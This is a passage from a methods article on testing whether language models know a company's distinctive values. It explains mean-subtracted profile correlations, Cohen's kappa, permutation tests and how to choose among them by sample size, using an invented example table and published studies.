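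He also showed that a judge with weak information should treat people as nearly alike. Let r be the correlation between predicted and actual differences, and let s be the spread of the predictions divided by the real spread. Relative to predicting the average for everyone, the squared error is

1 + s² − 2rs

If r is 0.4 and the predictions vary as much as the real answers (s = 1), the error is 1.2, which is worse than ignoring the differences between companies. The best choice is s = r, which gives 0.84. So a model with some information about each company can score worse than a generic list if its lists are too distinctive. A poor accuracy score doesn't prove that the model lacks this information, and correlations are a better test of whether it has any.

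Such correlations are low for differences between countries, probably the closest published parallel to differences between companies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies consider 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies was 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. The estimates also varied less than half as much as the real ratings. By Cronbach's rule, even that seems too much variation for such weak correlations.

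Accuracy differed greatly by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. None of the models recovered the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Models may find it similarly hard to distinguish the values of two banks.

A profile correlation compares the model's shares with the employees' shares across all the values for one company. It is often high because both profiles resemble the average company's. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, discusses this overlap between similarity and normativeness, which is how closely a profile follows the average one. The usual solution is to separate the normative component from the distinctive one, which *A More Complete Picture of Personality* defines as the sample averages and an individual's deviations from them, respectively.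 The validator subtracts the average company's profile from both the model's and the employees' profiles, then correlates what remains.

In this invented example, two models predict the share of employees who name each value:

| Value | Average company | Employees here | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 60% | 55% | 65% | 45% |
| Collaboration | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Respect | 40% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
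| Innovation | 30% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Candour | 10% | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Frugality | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Raw correlation with employees | | | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Correlation after subtracting the average | | | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Model 1 has the higher raw correlation but does little more than describe the average company. Model 2 makes some large errors but correctly predicts that candour is unusually common at this company and that integrity and respect are less common than elsewhere.

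Removing Candour lowers Model 2's distinctive correlation from 0.81 to 0.42. Correlations over six values are very unstable, so a real test needs more values or, better, deviations pooled over many companies.

Subtracting the average gives rare values less influence than rarity weights do. Frugality is twice as common at this company as at the average company, but it deviates by only 5 percentage points, the same as integrity. A value that one employee in 30 mentions therefore has little effect on the result, but the method can also overlook a rare value that really is several times more common at this company.

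Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show how much of a language model's apparent accuracy can come from the average. They analysed predictions of 1,728 people's answers to 133 survey questions, which GPT-4.1 made from detailed records of each person. The average prediction for a question had a correlation of 0.774 with the average human answer. But when the researchers subtracted the average human answer from both the predictions and the real answers, the squared correlation between the deviations was only 4.44%. (This isn't a fall from 0.774 to 0.0444, because one figure describes whole questions and the other describes individual people.)

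The model's predictions contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036%. But on a 100-point accuracy scale, the model scored 75.80, while predicting each participant's answer from the average of the others scored 76.91. Either test alone would have been misleading, because the model looks successful on the permutation test and useless when compared with the average.

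Unreliable surveys can also cause low correlations. Ahn and colleagues used a second dataset, in which people answered the same questions twice, to estimate that a perfect predictor could explain only 61.2% of the variation in deviations. The model explained 5.28% in that dataset, about 9% of the limit. A validator can estimate a similar limit by splitting each company's employees in half and correlating the two halves' deviations from the average company.

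The average being subtracted should come from a suitable group. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracted separate averages for men and women because their typical profiles can differ. For company values, subtracting the industry average removes credit for knowing the industry's typical values, much as shuffling within an industry does.

The method also works for groups and for free text. Buchtel and Ma asked American and Chinese participants to describe ideal behaviour in various social roles, coded more than 3,600 descriptions into 71 categories, and compared the resulting profiles. Coding employee comments would produce much the same kind of data.

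### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two coders that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each coder says yes.

Kappa can be applied to company values in two ways. One is to compare a generated list with one company's reported values, label by label. Of the 62 values in the 2020 study, List A and the employees both include three and both leave out 55, so they agree on 58, or 94%. But two random sets of five would agree on 85% of the labels on average, mostly because both omit nearly everything. Kappa is therefore 0.56 for List A. List B, which has two matches, has a kappa of 0.35.

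So kappa favours List A, as does the unweighted F-score of 0.60, which kappa approaches as the number of labels grows. Its expected agreement depends only on the lengths of the two lists, so it treats integrity and frugality as equally likely guesses. Kappa therefore doesn't correct for how common each value is across companies.

The other way is to compare the model with the employees on one value across many companies. This version does correct for uneven prevalence. If employees report integrity at 65 of 100 companies and the model lists it for all 100, they agree 65% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 65%, so kappa is zero.

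A high kappa for a value still doesn't show that the model has information about individual companies. Suppose ten of 100 companies are builders, and employees report safety at eight of the builders and two of the other companies. A model that lists safety for all the builders and no other company matches the employees' reports at 96 companies and has a kappa of 0.78, although it uses only the industry. Kappa also measures agreement on safety across all the companies, so it can't be used to judge any one company's list.

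Kappa is very unstable for rare values. If employees report frugality at two of 100 companies, and the model lists it for one of those and one other, agreement is 98% but kappa is only 0.49. Losing that one match, so that the model lists frugality only for two companies where employees don't report it, lowers kappa to −0.02. For a value that half of companies have, 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

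### Which method to use

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Effect of one rare match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity weights | One company's reports and a prevalence table | The table suits the company and the survey | Large |
| Mismatched comparison | Lists and reports for several companies, or many lists and one company's reports | Without real knowledge, any pairing is as likely as another | Small in the average over companies |
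| Identification | The same | The candidates are similar enough to be a fair test | Can decide one company's result |
| Distinctive correlation | Shares of employees at many companies | The average profile is accurate | Small if few employees name the value |
| Kappa for each value | Yes-or-no reports from many companies | Expected agreement describes an uninformed model | Large for that value, none for others |

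With five companies, the mismatched comparison is the best choice. There are 120 ways to pair the lists with the companies, so the p-value can be as low as 0.008, but one unusual company can determine the result. Comparing each company's list with lists for 100 other companies also helps, as does letting employees choose among the five lists. Subtracting an average isn't reliable with so few companies. If the share of employees who name a value typically varies by 20 percentage points between companies, an average over the other four has a standard error of 10 points.

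With 50 companies, that standard error is about 3 points, and distinctive correlations become useful. The permutation test should probably still be the main result, with the identification rate beside it to show the size of the effect. An uninformed model would correctly identify one of the 50 companies on average. If several companies share an industry, the validator should repeat the test within industries.

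With 500 companies, all the methods are practical, and a computer can score the 250,000 pairs quickly. Almost any real knowledge will give a low p-value, so the effect size matters more. The most informative result is probably the correlation between the model's and the employees' deviations from the industry average, pooled over companies. Correlations or kappas for individual values can then show which values the model gets right, an approach Eriksson and colleagues used for behaviours.

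Rarity weights are most useful when there is only one company to test and no comparable survey elsewhere, because a published prevalence table can then substitute for the missing companies, though with all the problems of using official values. The weights also show which matches make a list distinctive, while a permutation test gives only an overall result. In a mismatched comparison, they can make real knowledge easier to detect, because matches on common values also occur at the wrong companies and mostly add noise. In that case, the validator should run the test with and without weights and, if only the weighted version shows a difference, check the rare matches behind it by hand.
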